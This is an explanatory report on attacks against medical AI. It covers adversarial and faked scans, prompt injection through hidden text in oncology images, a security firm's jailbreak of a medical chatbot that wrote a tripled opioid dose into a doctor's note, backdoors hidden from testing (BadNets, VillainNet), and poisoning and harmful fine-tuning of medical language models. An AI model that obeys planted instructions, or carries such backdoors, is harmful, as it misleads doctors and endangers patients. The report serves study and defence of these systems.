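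The readers only had to say whether each image was genuine, so these figures do not measure how often they would have given a wrong diagnosis. In practice, readers would be less likely to detect fakes because they would not normally be looking for them, but they would have the patient's history and earlier images for comparison. The images had a lower resolution than ordinary mammograms, so the study does not show how the fakes would look at full resolution.

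### Where the change has to happen

A falsified scan must be in place before the radiologist reads it, but an invisible change only has to reach the model's copy. An attacker needs to know more about the model to make an invisible change, because the change has to suit that model or at least a similar one. An added tumour doesn't have to be tailored in this way, because it contains the signs that any model or doctor would use to detect a real one.

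An attacker who breaks into the archive could alter every scan the hospital stores. In a quick internet search in 2019, Mirsky and colleagues found 842 archive servers exposed to the internet. An attacker who breaks into the computer that controls a scanner could alter the images from that machine, and one who breaks into a radiologist's computer could alter only the images that person opens. The attacker could get in remotely, for instance by sending office staff a fraudulent email, or could enter the building.

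Mirsky and colleagues tested the second route with one hospital's permission. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, went to the CT scanner's room and placed a small computer between the scanner and the archive network. This took 30 seconds. They could then control the device wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

The researchers scanned a medical dummy to avoid interfering with patients, and the device intercepted the scan. The hospital's network sent it in readable form, even over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted. Within ten minutes the researchers also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The archive software had over 2,000 installations, and its supplier told the researchers that the hospitals using it did not encrypt this traffic.

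This is strong evidence that someone could reach the scans in that hospital in 2019, but it does not show how many hospitals would be as easy to enter today. The tests of access and deception were separate, and no radiologist at that hospital made a diagnosis from an altered scan. Nothing in either test suggests that the two could not be combined.

Some people can alter images without breaking into a system. A doctor can alter a photograph of a patient's skin before uploading it, and a company can alter trial images before submitting them to a regulator. The best-known argument about motives centres on these doctors and companies.

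### Who would gain from a wrong diagnosis?

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, argued that financial incentives would lead to such attacks in medicine. In the United States, doctors and hospitals earn more when insurers approve more claims, and insurers save money when they reject them. Both sides already adjust what they submit or accept. Some providers, for example, "upcode", which means they bill for a more expensive service than the patient received. The article describes medical fraud as a $250 billion industry.

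The main example from Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues is a dermatologist who wants to be paid for removing harmless moles. Suppose the insurer requires a model to confirm that a mole looks malignant. The doctor might first send pictures of other patients' moles. If the insurer starts checking whose skin is in the picture, the doctor could then alter the right patient's picture invisibly. They also mention a less obvious method: rotating the image to an angle that the model misreads. This would be hard to call fraud, since a dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle.

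Insurers have the opposite incentive. In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues imagined a rule that obliges insurers to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms severe enough disease. An insurer could then reduce its costs by altering mildly positive images so that the model classified them as negative. If regulators let software measure whether tumours had shrunk, drug companies might alter only the images taken after treatment to exaggerate the shrinkage.

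The argument depends on software making the final decision on payments or approvals, which was mostly a prediction in 2019. The researchers who made it had found no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard institute where two of them worked, wrote that adversarial examples had not yet had a significant impact outside research. The existing fraud shows that people have a motive, but also that they can make a great deal of money without altering any images.

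### Newer models have the same weakness

Image changes of the size that Finlayson and colleagues used in 2018 still work on newer models. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a chest X-ray model for detecting COVID-19 that gave wrong diagnoses at ε = 0.021. The changes were invisible until the researchers amplified them tenfold.

Some researchers hoped for a time that a newer design, the vision transformer, would be harder to fool with altered images. It divides an image into small squares and calculates how they relate to one another. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, a study of cancer imaging, mentioned evidence that vision transformers are more robust but tested only an older design.

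Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, attacked seven vision transformers made for pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope. Developers train these foundation models on very large collections of slides and then build many diagnostic tools on them, so a weakness in one model could affect every tool that uses it.

The attack used a single faint pattern for all images. *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* had already shown that one pattern could mislead a medical model on many images, and Wang and colleagues showed that such a pattern could also mislead other models. They computed the pattern on one model, whose accuracy at recognising nine types of tissue fell to 12.27%, about as good as guessing. The same pattern reduced the accuracy of a second model, Virchow2, from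 97.23% to 25.52%, and of a third, Prov-GigaPath, from 96.42% to 48.69%. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

Computing the pattern took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. It reduced accuracy by only about 20% on images from a different collection, so the attack's effect depends on how closely the target's images resemble those the attacker used. The researchers conclude that even proprietary diagnostic systems are at risk, but their experiments don't show this. They tested openly available models on small pieces of tissue, while a real diagnosis combines many such pieces from a whole slide.

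General-purpose AI models that accept images are vulnerable too. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a case study in which invisible changes made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 misread chest X-rays with confidence. In *When Background Matters* (2026), Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues attacked six models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by changing only the background of each image and leaving the part a doctor would examine the same. They used other, freely available models to compute changes that would draw the target model's attention away from the disease. In one example, a model described a brain scan with a possible tumour as completely normal.

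Ghosh and colleagues had another language model score the attack's success from 0 to 1, based on how plausible and how wrong the diagnosis was. The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL, an open model, but less than 0.5 on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and MedVLM-R1, a medical model. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the step-by-step reasoning that both models do before answering. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the models differ in many other ways.

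The exact scores deserve little weight because some figures in the paper's text disagree with its tables, and because a language model's score does not measure the share of patients who would get a wrong diagnosis. The paper also describes changing the text given to the model along with the image, which would require more access than altering a scan alone.

Both of these larger studies allowed bigger changes than the 2% limit of 2018, probably because it is hard to fool a model without having a copy of it. Ghosh and colleagues allowed changes of about 6% of the brightness range, and Wang and colleagues allowed about 8%. When Ghosh and colleagues cut their limit to a quarter of its original size, the score on the open model QwenVL fell from 0.74 to 0.43. Bigger changes are also easier to see, particularly on plain grey images such as X-rays.

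Developers can make a model more robust by including altered images in its training data, but *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) cites tests in which models trained this way remained somewhat vulnerable. It also examines whether an attacker could make a model fail with an image that differs noticeably from the original but still passes for a normal X-ray. This would combine the two methods, because the attacker could make larger changes without adding a false tumour.

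The weakness has therefore persisted through several generations of models, at least in the laboratory. Neither Wang's team nor Ghosh's tested a device that a regulator had authorised for diagnosis, so it is unclear how far their results apply to products in use.

### Why not just change the report?

Anyone who can alter a scan in a hospital's archive may well be able to alter the written report too, which is much easier because changing "disease" to "no disease" requires no GAN. An attacker who has access to the report and wants to harm one patient quickly therefore doesn't need to alter the scan. The same is true of an intruder who can change the results that an autonomous system such as LumineticsCore sends back to a clinic.

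If an attacker edits only the written report, it will contradict the scan. The radiologist who wrote it may remember the case, and a surgeon who opens the images before operating will probably notice. If the attacker falsifies the scan before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist will write a false report in good faith. A second radiologist, an insurer's auditor or a court expert checking the same file will then tend to confirm it. Someone making a false insurance claim for a spinal fracture would need a falsified scan, because an investigation would expose an edited report.

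Altering the image also suits an attacker who cannot change the result. In Finlayson and colleagues' example, a dermatologist can change the photograph but not the output of the insurer's model. Sending another patient's picture would be simpler, but eye photographs, X-rays and skin images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could detect that the picture belongs to someone else. An altered picture of the right patient would pass that check.

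Mirsky and colleagues describe a form of blackmail in which the attacker changes a few scans and demands money to reveal which ones. If no untouched copies exist, the hospital can't fix the problem by having radiologists read the scans again, as it could if only the reports had been edited. Digital signatures from the scanner would expose the changes if the hospital checked them.

Later tests can expose a falsified scan. A biopsy at the site of a fake tumour would find healthy tissue, and a new scan at another hospital would show the patient's real lungs. But some attackers would have achieved their aim by then. A politician who withdraws from an election after a false cancer diagnosis cannot easily re-enter it a month later, and a patient whose cancer the attacker hid would have lost treatment time.

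Invisible changes are useful in fewer situations, because anyone who examines the image may see that the model is wrong. They suit an attacker who needs a certain answer from the model and an image that will look genuine if someone checks it later. Finlayson and colleagues expect such an attacker to choose borderline cases, such as a mole that experts could reasonably call either benign or malignant. A reviewer who disagreed with the model in such a case would have little reason to suspect tampering.

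## Can an attacker give orders to a medical language model?

An attacker can mislead a language model with ordinary sentences, without computing a pattern of pixels or faking a tumour. Researchers have hidden short instructions in cancer images that made general-purpose models describe the organs as healthy. In January 2026, testers got a public medical chatbot to recommend three times the usual starting dose of an opioid painkiller. Neither group changed a real patient's treatment, and the company behind the chatbot says its prescription service has safeguards that the testers didn't face.

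### Why a model may obey a patient's record

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a hospital, software would assemble this sequence from several sources, usually starting with the developer's system prompt. The patient's notes, a laboratory report and a letter from another clinic might follow, and then the doctor's question. Labels mark where each part begins, but the labels are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give the developer's instructions more weight than a sentence in a letter, but the model has no separate input that accepts only commands.

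Databases are vulnerable to a similar attack, SQL injection, which Kaspersky's researchers used at the start of their audit of a carmaker. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. They can't do the same for a language model, because it has to interpret the whole sequence together to be useful.

Deleting every instruction from the record wouldn't work either, because medical notes contain many legitimate ones. A surgeon may write that the patient must stop a blood thinner before an operation, or a family doctor may ask for another kidney test in a week. A model that summarises the record has to report these orders but ignore similarly worded ones addressed to the model itself. It can often tell them apart from context, but careful wording can mislead it.

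In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025), Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues expect prompt injection to affect language models in general and to be hard to fix, because a hijacked model is only following the instructions it received. Poisoning differs in that the attacker corrupts the model before anyone uses it. The same tendency to follow instructions explains why printed signs could mislead driving models that had correctly detected the obstacle in front of them.

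### The user's own session and another patient's data

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection. In the direct form, the user types the manipulative text. A patient might try to get a dose that the chatbot should refuse, or ask a poorly secured hospital assistant for a list of other people's diagnoses. If the model can only reply to that user, the patient is the person most likely to be harmed.

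In the indirect form, a third party plants an instruction in material the model will process later. Goh and colleagues give the example of clinical notes that one hospital imports from another. A doctor then asks for an ordinary summary and receives one that follows the planted instruction, but a log of the doctor's questions would show nothing unusual. Earlier researchers had shown that instructions in web pages and emails could hijack applications that read them, but Goh and colleagues describe the hospital version as a possibility and did not test it.

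A third party needs a way into another patient's data, which could be a break-in at the clinic, a dishonest employee or perhaps just a forged referral letter. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or even a copy of it, whereas most of the invisible changes to images required one or the other.

The damage also depends on what the surrounding software lets the model do. A clinician can correct a discharge letter that the model drafts, but if the model can change the medication list by itself, a planted instruction may take effect before anyone reads it. Goh and colleagues recommend that such a model prepare medication changes for a clinician to approve.

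### Hidden instructions in cancer images

Clusmann and colleagues took one image from each of 18 patients with confirmed cancer, with three images each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photography and microscope slides. They asked four general-purpose models to describe each image, then repeated the request with an added instruction to name the organ but call it healthy.

The instruction was in the text that accompanied the image, in the image itself, or in another image that the model received just before. The lettering inside an image was plainly visible, very faint or very small. A person could easily overlook the faint or small lettering.

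The table gives the share of answers in which each model failed to report the cancer.

| Model | No added instruction | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Planted instructions raised GPT-4o's rate of missed cancers by 67 percentage points, the largest increase of any model, although it was the second most accurate on unaltered images. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the most accurate model, rose by 40 points. Accuracy on unaltered images is therefore a poor predictor of how a model will respond to a planted instruction.

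Faint lettering worked about as well as plain lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much worse on the two Claude models. Claude 3 Opus missed 35% of cancers on unaltered images, 69% with plain lettering and 14% with faint lettering. Faint lettering is very unlikely to have made the model better at finding cancer, but with so few images, chance can greatly change the results for individual conditions.

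The attack worked on every type of scan, although less often on ultrasound and endoscopy (32%) than on microscope slides (61%). An instruction in the preceding image was less effective than one in the image the model had to describe.

The researchers then tried to defend the models by instructing them to answer ethically, having a second copy of the model check the first answer for signs of manipulation, and combining the two methods. None of these defenses worked for three of the models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the ethical instruction cut the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. A second copy is a weak check because it receives the same image with the same hidden instruction and may follow it too.

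These percentages come from chat models from 2024, not from any hospital product. The researchers gave the models a single image with no medical history, and even without an attack the models missed between one in six and two in five cancers. Every image showed cancer, so the study didn't test whether hidden text could cause false alarms. It does show that the attack needs very little skill, because the attacker only has to write a sentence and get it into the image or the request. Clusmann and colleagues suggest that the text could arrive on a disc from an outside imaging clinic, or be added by a malicious browser extension that alters what a doctor sends to the model. A radiologist who looked at the image would still see the tumour.

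### Medical knowledge does not protect a model

A model can do well in a medical exam and still be easy to mislead. In *Ensuring Safety and Trust*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) compared models' medical knowledge with their resistance to being misled. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on medical tasks, 100 for each of ten aspects of safety. One aspect, "Defense", covers resistance to malicious input. They tested medical knowledge with MedQA, a separate set of questions from the US medical licensing exam.

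All the models scored lower on safety than on the exam. GPT-4 answered 84% of the exam questions correctly but scored 73% on safety. It was the only one of 11 models to score above 60% on resistance to malicious input. Five medical experts who answered a sample of the questions did much better than the models at resisting malicious input.

The two models with extra medical training had the lowest overall safety scores, 22% and 29%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the additional training may have weakened earlier safety training, or that these models never had much of it. Giving the models the same safety guidelines as the human experts made almost no difference.

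Choosing the right option in a test is easier to measure than refusing an instruction buried in a long record, and a model that does the first well may still fail at the second. The models are also at least two years old. Ghosh's team tested newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but with altered image backgrounds, so their results don't show how often those models obey planted text. In October 2026, Goh and colleagues still treated prompt injection as an unsolved risk, but they cited the 2025 oncology study rather than a new medical test.

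### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a New York company that runs an online clinic, has an AI chatbot that renews prescriptions for people in Utah. State law normally reserves this task for licensed professionals. A 2024 law allows Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to temporarily suspend such rules for one company so the state can test a product under supervision.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, dates the agreement with Doctronic to 6 January 2026. Becker's Hospital Review, relying on a Politico report, reports that the programme started in December (*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*).

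Patients confirm their identity on a website and name the drug they need. The chatbot checks a pharmacy database for a valid prescription and asks about the patient's medical history. It can renew the prescription if it finds no problem, and otherwise it passes the patient to a Doctronic doctor, according to KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press report. Renewals last 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

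Most reports put the number of drugs the AI can renew at 190. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives 191 and mentions psychiatric drugs and birth control, while *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a paper from Stanford, gives 192. KSL reports that the state has removed several drugs since the launch over safety concerns, including one for irregular heartbeats. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) counts two removals.

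The programme excludes opioids and other controlled substances, which the law restricts because people may misuse them. This removes the most obvious reason to attack it. Some of the remaining drugs can still do serious harm at their normal dose. Alan Smith, who chairs the medical board, told the Associated Press that the list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

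On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They wrote that they had learned of it only after it started, and that every renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the programme was already safe because a doctor reviewed each renewal. The American College of Physicians acknowledged this in a letter to the board's chair but objected to any later move to renewals without a doctor's review at the time.

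### Do doctors still approve every renewal?

Becker's Hospital Review wrote in January that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the software would handle that class alone. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the chatbot was renewing prescriptions "without a doctor". The state's April letter contradicts both reports, describing a first phase in which a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

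The state's version is better supported. Constantin cites the Associated Press, but according to the AP report that KSL carried, doctors were reviewing all the orders for the time being. Seven months into the programme, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that there were still "doctors in the loop". "Without a doctor" may mean that patients don't need an appointment, or it may refer to the automatic renewals that the company expected to introduce soon.

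Doctors therefore still approved every renewal in July, and probably in October. *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an October article on the Hungarian news site Origo, reported that each renewal needed a doctor's approval. The article repeats data from the spring, so it is weak evidence of what was happening in Utah in October.

According to the state's letter, a clinician will review renewals soon after the software issues them in phase two, and clinicians will check only a random sample in phase three. Fierce Healthcare reports that sampling starts in phase two, at 10% of cases. If someone manipulated a renewal, a review of every case would give a doctor a chance to catch it, though perhaps after the patient had collected the drug. With a 10% sample, there is a 90% chance that no doctor would look at that renewal. Sampling works better against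 repeated attacks. If someone manipulated 20 renewals, there would be an 88% chance of at least one landing in the sample, though the reviewer would still have to recognise the manipulation.

The first five months of results don't settle how much checking is necessary. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. Out of 1,000 requests, that would leave about 65 recommended renewals for which the doctor first wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second doctor usually considered the extra information unnecessary. The reviewers work for Doctronic, and the state has begun an independent review. None of these figures measure how the software performs when someone tries to deceive it.

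Utah has since approved other programmes in which doctors reduce their oversight on a schedule. On 5 October, Nolla Health began offering AI-generated prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. The software bases its choice on a scan of the patient's face and a medical history. HealthDay reports that a doctor checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. For the next 400 patients, a doctor reviews prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out, and from then on checks at least 10% once a month. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes another service, August AI, that will renew prescriptions much as Doctronic does and later have doctors review them after they go out.

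### The test of Doctronic's public chatbot

Mindgard, a London security company, describes its test of Doctronic's public medical advice chatbot in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*. Mindgard sells tests of this kind, so alarming results are good for its business. The testers got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions and then to accept invented official notices as genuine medical guidance.

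The chatbot then repeated false claims about vaccines and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. These answers appeared only in the testers' conversations, so at that point they could not mislead anyone else. The altered painkiller dose posed a wider risk because it went into a note for a doctor.

Before a video appointment, Doctronic's chatbot writes the doctor a SOAP note, a standard summary of a patient's symptoms, findings, assessment and treatment plan. The testers' false guidance gave the standard starting dose of the opioid OxyContin as 30 milligrams every 12 hours, three times the usual amount. They then posed as a patient with back pain and asked only for the standard dose. The chatbot put the tripled dose in the note as its own recommendation, so the doctor would have no reason to suspect the patient of asking for too much.

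Mindgard also found that Doctronic stored the note and added it to the same user's later conversations, so the false dose came back in a new chat without further manipulation. The attack was direct, since the testers manipulated their own session, but its result could reach a doctor who had not seen the conversation.

The testers didn't request any prescriptions or interfere with real consultations, so the test doesn't show whether a doctor would have followed the note. Mindgard acknowledges that US doctors can't prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. It is concerned more broadly that a busy doctor may trust a professional-looking summary, and that the same method could alter the dose of a less conspicuous drug.

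Mindgard says the testers first contacted Doctronic on 23 January, and that an employee replied the same day and passed their findings to an internal team. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that Doctronic's support system then closed the complaint twice before the end of the month, the second time after the testers had warned that the flaws remained and that they would publish them. The testers published the flaws on 3 March.

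### What the test proves about the prescription service

Pavelle replied in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* that Mindgard had tested a different system. He said the Utah service identifies the drug from the patient's medical records and can renew only what a doctor has already prescribed. It checks doses against outside databases and refers unusual behaviour to a doctor. He told Axios that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances, whatever appears in a conversation or note.

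His main point was that text in a chat doesn't authorise a prescription. If the service works as he describes, an attacker can get the chatbot to write a tripled dose, but separate program code still takes the dose from the existing prescription and rejects any drug that isn't on the list. This is much stronger protection than giving the model safety instructions, because a false press release can't change what ordinary program code does.

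But only the company has described these safeguards in detail. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version of the chatbot existed. The state has also looked at the test. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page on the programme from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, acknowledges possible weaknesses under hostile use but concludes that the safeguards make harm to "typical users" much less likely. That conclusion doesn't cover attackers, though the office adds that fixed blocks prevent the service from dispensing controlled substances. About three months after the launch, the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents.

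Mindgard's test shows that someone could manipulate a medical chatbot from the same company, and that the false advice could enter a note meant for a doctor. It doesn't show that anyone could obtain a wrong drug or dose through the Utah service. Pavelle's reply doesn't fully address whether a patient should still be taking a drug. A fixed list can establish that a blood thinner is renewable, and a database can supply the dose, but whether the patient still needs it depends partly on what the patient tells the chatbot.

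A patient with an ulcer could get an unsafe renewal by denying that they have one, which might deceive a human doctor too. Prompt injection would add to this risk if it made the chatbot skip its questions or write a reassuring summary that left out a worrying answer. The reviewing doctor would then rely on a false account, as in Mindgard's test. Finding out whether this is possible would require testing the Utah service itself.

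A third party currently has fewer ways to insert instructions, because the service relies mainly on pharmacy data and the patient's own answers. That could change, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether to require access to the health record kept by the patient's regular clinic. The record could reveal an ulcer that the patient had forgotten to mention. But if the chatbot read the free text of letters and notes, it would also read any instruction that someone else had planted there.

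## Can the attack be built in before the system is used?

Researchers have built attacks into models before use, at least in the laboratory. They have trained image models that read traffic signs correctly until a small sticker appears, and medical language models that pass the usual exams but advise patients against vaccination. An attacker who tampers with a product before delivery doesn't have to break into it later, and the tampering reaches every customer who installs the product.

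### Data, model and supplier

Developers train a model on a large collection of examples, which may come from the internet, from outside firms or from their own vehicles and hospitals. An attacker can poison this training data by adding false examples, which the model then learns from. *Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, distinguishes data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model itself.

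Many developers start from a model that someone else has published rather than train one from scratch. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* describes PoisonGPT, an altered copy of the open language model GPT-J. Its makers edited the model so that certain words prompted it to give false information. They put it on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, to show how easily someone might download it without knowing it had been tampered with.

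A supplier of hardware or updates has the easiest access, because customers install whatever it delivers. The supplier can build a hidden function into a control unit or a scanner at the factory, or add one later in an update.

### Why ordinary test scores stay the same

*BadNets* (2017) is an early demonstration of a backdoor in an image model. The researchers added pictures of stop signs to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. Each stop sign had a sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower on it, about the size of a sticky note. The trained models then classified more than 90% of stop signs with such a sticker as speed-limit signs.

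In a related test on handwritten digits, the researchers found parts of the model that responded only to the trigger, the pattern that sets off the backdoor. When the trigger was absent, the rest of the model worked as usual, so a developer who tests such a model on ordinary pictures will get about the same score as for a model without a backdoor.

Poisoning that harms a model's general performance is easier to notice than a backdoor. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024), a review, argues that a model damaged in this way is unlikely to go into production, and therefore considers backdoors the more severe weakness.

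Testing every possible trigger is impractical. A pattern of three by three squares, each in one of eight colours, has more than 134 million versions, even at a single size and position. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) instead used the movements of one or more other vehicles as the trigger in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*. In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues poisoned data from the controller's operation so that a particular driving manoeuvre or a patch on the road set off the backdoor.

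A supervised trial, such as the one Oxipit recommends for its X-ray software, is a good way to find ordinary errors, but it also would not reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appeared during the trial.

Testers can also examine a model for traces of a backdoor without guessing the trigger. A more recent attack greatly increases the resources this kind of check requires.

### One bad subnetwork among billions

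A car's computer has to balance accuracy against speed. In a storm, the car drives slowly and has time to run a large model that copes better with poor visibility, but in sunshine it drives faster and needs quicker answers. A SuperNet is a single model containing many smaller ones, called subnetworks, that the car can switch between as conditions change. The subnetworks share weights, which saves memory, and there can be as many as 10¹⁹ of them.

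The subnetworks in a SuperNet share weights, which normally makes a backdoor easy to find. In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) first poisoned a SuperNet in the usual way. The backdoor worked in nearly every subnetwork they sampled, so a tester could have found it by checking almost any of them. When they poisoned only one chosen subnetwork, the backdoor still spread to many others.

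VillainNet keeps the backdoor from spreading to other subnetworks. During training, the attacker teaches the chosen subnetwork to give a wrong answer when the trigger appears, and teaches other subnetworks to answer correctly for the same picture. This correction is stronger for subnetworks that differ more from the chosen one, for instance in how much computing they need. An attacker could therefore target the large subnetworks that a car uses in storms and leave those it uses in fair weather almost unaffected.

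Oygenblik and colleagues tried this on two SuperNets, using one set of everyday pictures and one of traffic signs, with a coloured square as the trigger. They report that the attack succeeded about 99% of the time when the trigger appeared and the chosen subnetwork was active, but individual results ranged from 75% to 99.9%. Accuracy on unaltered traffic signs remained at about 94 to 96%.

They then estimated how many randomly chosen subnetworks a tester would have to check before finding one that revealed the backdoor. The average was 66, so testing would take about 66 times as much work as for an ordinary backdoor. Across the 12 set-ups, the number ranged from 15 to 250, and it was below 30 in half of them. These are expected values, so a tester could need more checks. If one subnetwork in 66 reveals the backdoor, a tester would have to check about 200 to have a 95% chance of finding one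 that does.

Testing could take more or less work than estimated. The researchers knew the trigger when they counted the affected subnetworks, while a real tester would also need a reliable way to detect an unknown one. But a carmaker whose cars only ever switch between, say, 20 subnetworks could test those 20 instead of choosing subnetworks at random.

The attacker needs to know the SuperNet's design and the rules the car uses to pick a subnetwork, and needs a way to interfere with training. Oygenblik and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish a poisoned SuperNet for others to reuse, work inside the company, or break into its training servers. The first route is plausible because training a SuperNet can take more than 1,000 hours of graphics processor time, which gives companies a reason to reuse an existing one.

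The team made models mislabel stored pictures but did not test the attack on a vehicle or a commercial system. Georgia Tech, where most of the team works, announced that attackers could take control of a self-driving taxi, hold its passengers hostage and threaten to crash it, but the experiments don't show this. Making a taxi misread a sign doesn't give the attacker control of it, and the taxi's map may contain the correct sign anyway.

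### A little false text in a large collection

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can read, so false medical claims are hard to keep out. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* in which Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of the training data, or one part in 100,000. Harmful answers to prompts meant to provoke them rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change.

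In a collection of ten billion words, one part in 100,000 is 100,000 words, about the length of a book, which one person could easily put online. The review calls the method cheap and technically simple. But the effect was fairly small, and a general rise in harmful answers doesn't let the attacker choose what the model tells a particular patient.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, but about a fifth of the answers it flagged were harmless.

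### Harmful medical advice from a retrained model

An attacker who can retrain a finished model has much more control over its output. Yang, Jin and colleagues tested this with real patients' hospital notes in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025). They asked models whether each patient should have a COVID-19 vaccine, which drugs to prescribe and which tests to order. The attacks were meant to make the models discourage vaccination, recommend ibuprofen with warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous to combine with it, and recommend unnecessary scans.

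In one attack, researchers added a harmful instruction to the model's system prompt. The maker of a medical app built on someone else's model could do this without the app's users noticing. In the other attack, the researchers fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case harmful answers. They trained on up to 1,000 notes and tested the models on about 200 others.

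The table gives the share of test notes for which two of the models gave each kind of advice.

| Model and condition | Recommends vaccine | Prescribes dangerous combination | Orders MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unaltered | 88.1% | 1.0% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o, harmful instruction | 6.5% | 61.2% | 93.5% |
| GPT-4o, harmful fine-tuning | 20.4% | 60.2% | 97.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, unaltered | 99.5% | 3.0% | 36.0% |
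| Llama 3.3 70B, harmful instruction | 2.5% | 86.0% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, harmful fine-tuning | 12.9% | 94.5% | 98.0% |

Fine-tuning on normal answers did not have these effects. After this fine-tuning, GPT-4o recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of patients and the dangerous combination for 0.5%. One smaller medical model, PMC-Llama 13B, mostly did not follow the harmful instruction because it was poor at following instructions in general. Harmful fine-tuning still made it prescribe the dangerous combination for 74% of patients.

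The harmful training was hard to detect from exam results. On the MedQA licensing questions, GPT-4o scored 78.9% after harmful vaccine training and 81.9% after normal vaccine training. It scored slightly higher after harmful training on ordering medical tests than after the normal equivalent. On another exam, the harmful vaccine training lowered its score by 3.7 percentage points, which is probably too much to be chance. But a hospital that saw only the lower score would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

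These models were easier to detect than a model with a secret trigger, because they gave bad advice whenever someone asked about the targeted subject. A hospital that asked one about vaccines for a few dozen patients would have noticed the pattern. The exams didn't reveal it because they test general medical knowledge. The models can give plausible reasons for bad advice, so a single answer may look like a cautious judgement about one patient.

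The attack needed a large share of harmful examples. For CT scans and X-rays, its effect kept growing until about 75% of the examples were harmful. Someone who slips a few false records into a hospital's data is therefore unlikely to get such strong results. The method better suits someone who fine-tunes a model and offers it to others. Yang and colleagues advise using fine-tuned models only from trusted sources.

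Harmful fine-tuning changed the model's weights more than normal fine-tuning did, but a buyer would need a clean version for comparison to detect tampering this way. Rewording the questions made the attack on GPT-4o much less effective, but this defence lost most of its value when the attacker had also trained the model on reworded questions.

### A patient monitor with a fixed internet address

The CMS8000, made by the Chinese company Contec, is a bedside monitor that shows a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Doctors act on its readings, though it isn't a diagnostic AI. In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned hospitals about it.

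CISA's *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor* reports a backdoor function with a fixed internet address in all three versions of the patient monitor's software that analysts examined. The monitor could download and run unverified files from this address. According to CISA's fact sheet, which SecurityWeek quotes, the address belonged to a university, with no link to a device maker or a hospital. CISA also found that the monitor could leak patient data.

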